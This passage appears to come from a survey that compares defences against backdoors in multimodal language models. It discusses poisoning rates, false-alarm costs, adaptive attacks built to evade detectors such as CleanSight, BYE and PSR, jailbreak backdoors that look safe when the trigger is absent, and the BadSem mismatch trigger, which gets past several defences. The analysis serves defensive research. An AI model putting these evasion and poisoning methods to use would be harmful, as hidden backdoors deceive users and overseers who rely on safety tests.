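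Reported changes in clean performance also depend on the baseline. In *BackdoorVLM*, fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on poisoned data raised its CIDEr score from 106.1 to about 126 and lowered its VQAv2 score from 76.7 to about 75. A team that used the original model as its baseline could therefore report a 19% gain or a 2% loss even if its defence had no effect on clean performance.

ZIP's results vary more across settings than most of the methods in the table differ from each other. Against a patch trigger on LLaVA-1.5, ZIP left an ASR of 80.47% on VQAv2 in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 5.78% on satellite images in Rong and colleagues' tests.

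### Pairs close enough to compare

The tests of BYE and PurMM share a trigger, a poisoning rate, two models and three datasets, but the undefended LLaVA-1.5 scored 91.72% on clean ScienceQA questions in BYE's tests and 87.26% in PurMM's. That gap is larger than the clean loss from either defence on this dataset, so the difference between −2.3% and −3.0% is too small to show which defence preserves clean performance better. The difference in ASR on InternVL2.5 is more informative, with PurMM leaving 31.52% on IconQA and 27.30% on Flickr30k, and BYE leaving 6.87% and 12.40%. A provider that holds the training data therefore has good reason to prefer BYE against small patches, but someone who only has the finished model cannot use it.

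Trap on Text, by Rong, Huang and colleagues, was tested on ScienceQA and IconQA with both models, as were these two defences. Its ASR was at most 0.30%, far below PurMM's on InternVL2.5. However, Trap on Text rejects suspicious queries, whereas PurMM tries to answer them.

CleanSight and PSR have the most similar tests. Both use LLaVA-1.5's adapter, COCO, VQAv2, the same six types of attack and the same target sentence, and two researchers worked on both studies. Averaged over the six attacks on COCO, CleanSight lowered the clean score by 1.1% and left an ASR of 0.1%, while PSR lowered the clean score by 0.3% and left an ASR of 0.8%. Neither advantage is secure, because the tests differed in size and setup. CleanSight's figures suggest about 256 test images per attack, compared with PSR's 5,000, and zero successes in 256 are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%. The undefended BadNets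 models also differed, with CIDEr scores of 135.70 and 120.70, and VLOOD replaced the whole answer in PSR's tests but inserted a phrase in CleanSight's. The practical choice depends more on whether the defender has the trusted original adapter that PSR needs or can accept the extra work that CleanSight requires on every query.

Running two defences on the same backdoored model avoids most of these problems. The OrthoPurify study did this for CleanSight and PurMM, and CleanSight did much better than PurMM against TrojVLM.

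### How the settings move each method

PSR has the simplest trade-off, since restoring more channels lowers both the ASR and the clean score. A larger weight on the discrepancy loss has much the same effect in the patch-based cross-view defence. RobustIT's ASR rises and falls irregularly as its momentum increases, so a defender could not use that setting to increase security.

BYE's separation threshold mainly affects how much good data the defender throws away. The ScienceQA set has 6,218 examples, about 5,596 of them clean, and the published precision and recall imply these counts:

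| Threshold | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 592 of 622 | 638 |
| 0.5 | 588 | 279 |
| 2.0 | 589 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 595 | 20 |

Without a threshold, BYE catches almost the same number of poisoned examples but loses 11% of the clean ones. A threshold set too high is more dangerous than one set too low, because BYE then finds no usable layer and gives no protection.

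CleanSight has one threshold for flagging queries and another for pruning visual tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, raising the flagging threshold reduced false alarms, and the detector still caught nearly all triggered queries. The false-positive rate also depends on the number of clean reference examples, and was just under 20% with only about ten. In Trap on Text, a higher entropy threshold rejects more queries, both clean and triggered.

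Defenders who do not know the trigger can measure how any of these settings affects clean performance but not attack success, so they must assume that a setting chosen using a different attack will also suit the one they face.

### What false alarms cost

Detectors look worse once the rarity of attacks enters the calculation. Let r be the share of queries that carry a trigger, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean queries that it wrongly flags. Then

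share of alarms that are real = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

Suppose a detector flags every triggered query (d = 100%) and 1% of clean ones (f = 1%), and one query in 100,000 carries a trigger. In a million queries, it flags all 10 triggered ones and about 10,000 of the 999,990 clean ones, so about one flagged query in 1,000 carries a trigger.

CleanSight's threshold is set for a false-positive rate of 1%, but the measured rates in Zhang and colleagues' appendix range from 0 to 8%. For BadNets with half the data poisoned, the rate was 4%. The threshold is a rough estimate because it is the 99th percentile of only 200 clean examples and so depends on the two or three most extreme.

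| Queries with a trigger | Real alarms if f = 1% | Real alarms if f = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.10% | 0.025% |

If the model has no backdoor, every alarm is false. The provider also cannot discover an attack this rare by counting alarms, because a total of 10,000 varies by about 100 in either direction by chance, which hides the ten real alarms.

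When CleanSight flags a query, it prunes the image and answers without human review, so a false alarm can make the answer worse. When Zhang and colleagues pruned every VQAv2 query instead of only the flagged ones, clean scores fell by 9 to 14 points. If pruning lowers scores on wrongly flagged queries by the same amount, and the score roughly equals the share of correct answers, then stopping ten attacks at the rate of 10,000 false alarms would lose about 900 to 1,400 correct answers. With a false-positive rate of 4%, the loss rises to between 3,500 and 5,800. The true loss could be higher, because the detector may flag the questions for which the model most needs the image.

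Averaged over all users, this is still a small loss of 0.1 points at 1% and up to 0.6 at 4%. A defence that lowers every answer's expected score by one point loses 10,000 correct answers in a million queries. PSR lowered LLaVA-1.5's VQAv2 accuracy by 2 points under BadNets but raised it slightly under Blended. Each mistake does more harm when a detector rejects queries, because the user gets no answer. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Trap on Text would withhold 10,000 answers in a million, although Rong, Huang and colleagues found almost no loss of clean performance on their multiple-choice questions.

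### Attacks designed against the defence

Several teams tested adaptive attacks on their own defences. Rong and colleagues tried to get past BYE by placing several patches at fixed grid points in each ScienceQA image, so that attention would not collapse onto a single place. BYE's precision fell from 98.82% to 78.81% and its recall from 94.69% to 88.56%, which left about 71 poisoned examples in the training set. But the retrained model's ASR was only 1.16%.

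The entropy formula may explain why a few extra patches do not help the attacker much. If each patch touches four visual tokens and attention spreads evenly over nine patches, the entropy is log 36 = 3.6. That is far below the 6.36 for attention spread over the whole image, and below the 4.5 that Rong and colleagues used as a fixed cut-off in one baseline. Attention to a trigger that covers the whole image can have higher entropy, and Liu and colleagues found BYE ineffective against such triggers.

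Zhang and colleagues considered attackers who control training and know how CleanSight works. They added a penalty, in three versions, to the attacker's loss and tested each version on LLaVA-1.5 with VQAv2. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) without and with CleanSight.

| What the attacker tries to keep normal | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of image to question attention | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 | 98.4 → 7.4 |
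| Distance from the clean examples | 88.4 → 0 | 98.8 → 0 | 52.7 → 4.2 |
| Even attention over the image | 89.4 → 0 | 97.6 → 0 | 100 → 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot fully hide the shift in attention without destroying the backdoor. The second row supports this for ISSBA, whose undefended ASR fell to 52.7%, but the first row does not. There, ISSBA lost little of its effectiveness, the detector missed 7% of triggered queries, and the remaining ASR was higher than in any of the team's ordinary tests of CleanSight. They report only one strength for each penalty, so it is unclear how well a more determined attacker could evade CleanSight. They also left out TrojVLM, the ordinary attack that CleanSight was least able to stop.

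Liu and colleagues tested PSR on Qwen3-VL captions against three training schemes. In the first, the attacker trains the adapter to keep captioning clean images well under the disturbances that PSR uses to score channels. In the second, the attacker also trains it to keep producing the target on triggered images under those disturbances. In the third, the attacker simulates the entire repair during training and optimises the backdoor to survive it. The table gives the ASR after PSR.

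| Attack | Ordinary training | Stable clean captions | Stable captions and target | Simulated repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.90 | 0.00 | 2.08 | 0.00 |
| TrojVLM | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WaNet | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Blended | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 2.94 |

These numbers are low, but the pattern casts doubt on the strength of the attacks. An attacker who knows the defence can fall back on ordinary training, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well as the ordinary one. In 9 of the 12 adaptive tests, the attack did worse. Liu and colleagues describe the simulated repair as the strongest scheme, yet it beat ordinary training only for Blended. The training may have failed to find a backdoor that survives, so these results don't show that none exists. The schemes also damaged the attacker's own model. PSR raised the clean CIDEr score in 11 of the 12 cases,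 probably because it undid some of that damage.

### What a fixed target phrase misses

Nearly all the studies in the table count an attack as successful if the output contains a set word or sentence, such as "banana" or "Backdoor Attack!". *BackdoorVLM* covers a wider range of target behaviours and scores each by its own rule.

| Behaviour | What counts as success | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
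| Targeted refusal | The output is exactly the set refusal | A refusal in other words |
| Malicious injection | The answer ends with the set phrase | The phrase anywhere else in the answer |
| Jailbreak | The answer begins "Sure, here is" | A harmful answer that begins differently |
| Concept substitution | "Banana" appears in place of "car" | Any other false object |
| Perceptual hijack | The answer names the main subject of the Mona Lisa | A false description that never names it |

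The ASR depends on the target behaviour even when the trigger stays the same. With 1% of the data poisoned, the blended trigger on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 72.2% of the time for the hijack but 29.9% for the injection. A defence tested on one fixed sentence may therefore perform quite differently on another target. CleanSight and BYE look for signs that a model is ignoring the question or most of the image, but a model that swaps one object for another still has to use both.

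Jailbreak results show why the ASR should be compared with the compliance rate without the trigger. Before any fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 complied with 35.6% of the benchmark's harmful requests. After training with the blended trigger at 1%, it complied with none when the trigger was absent and 95.4% when it was present. The training data included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, so the backdoored model would appear safer than the original in a test on ordinary images. With the patch at 1%, the model complied with 26.1% of requests without the trigger and 32.3% with it. The trigger therefore raised compliance by only 6.2 points, although the 32.3% alone would suggest a working backdoor.

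A low ASR also does not show that the user gets a correct answer, because a defence can stop the target phrase and still produce nonsense. PurMM's recovery scores measure answer quality on triggered images, and Zhang and colleagues measured the same for CleanSight. Assuming a detector that makes no mistakes, they found that CleanSight's answers to triggered images were nearly as good as its answers to clean ones, whereas the pixel purifiers' scores on triggered images were typically close to zero.

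Zhong and colleagues' own attack, BadSem, uses a mismatch between the question and the image as its trigger, instead of the usual patch, pattern or special word. For example, the backdoor activates when the question mentions a red curtain but the curtain in the image is white. If the curtain is red, the same question should get a normal answer. To make the poisoned examples, they changed a colour or an object in either the question or the image, and used three other MLLMs to check that the two no longer matched.

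With 250 poisoned examples added to 5,000 clean ones, the ASR was between 91% and 100% on all four models, and clean accuracy stayed close to that of models without the backdoor. This ASR is a generous measure because a question counts as a success if any of its mismatched versions produces the target word. If a question had five versions and each worked 40% of the time independently, 92% of questions would count. In a test with 2% poison, false activations were rare for objects but reached 6.8% for colours on LLaVA-1.5. Zhong and colleagues point out that users could set off the backdoor by accident, for instance by misnaming an object or a colour. Triggered queries might therefore be much more common than one in 100,000.

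None of the studies in the table tested BadSem, which uses a mismatch between the picture and the question as its trigger, and several of the defences have no obvious way to stop it. A purifier that preserves the picture's meaning also preserves the mismatch. Trap on Text replaces the question with random tokens, which removes the mismatch, so the second answer may look normal and the query would pass. Attention filters rely on the model attending to something irrelevant, but when Zhong and colleagues showed a backdoored LLaVA a photograph of a cat and asked about a dog, its attention went to the cat.

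Two simple defences left the attack success rate (ASR) high. With a system prompt telling the model to avoid misleading or unsafe questions, the ASR stayed between 93% and 100%, in many cases slightly higher than without the prompt. After fine-tuning on 500 clean examples for two epochs, it was between 81% and 100%, with a largest drop of 10 points. Clean fine-tuning probably achieves so little because ordinary questions describe the picture correctly, so the training data hardly ever contain the trigger.
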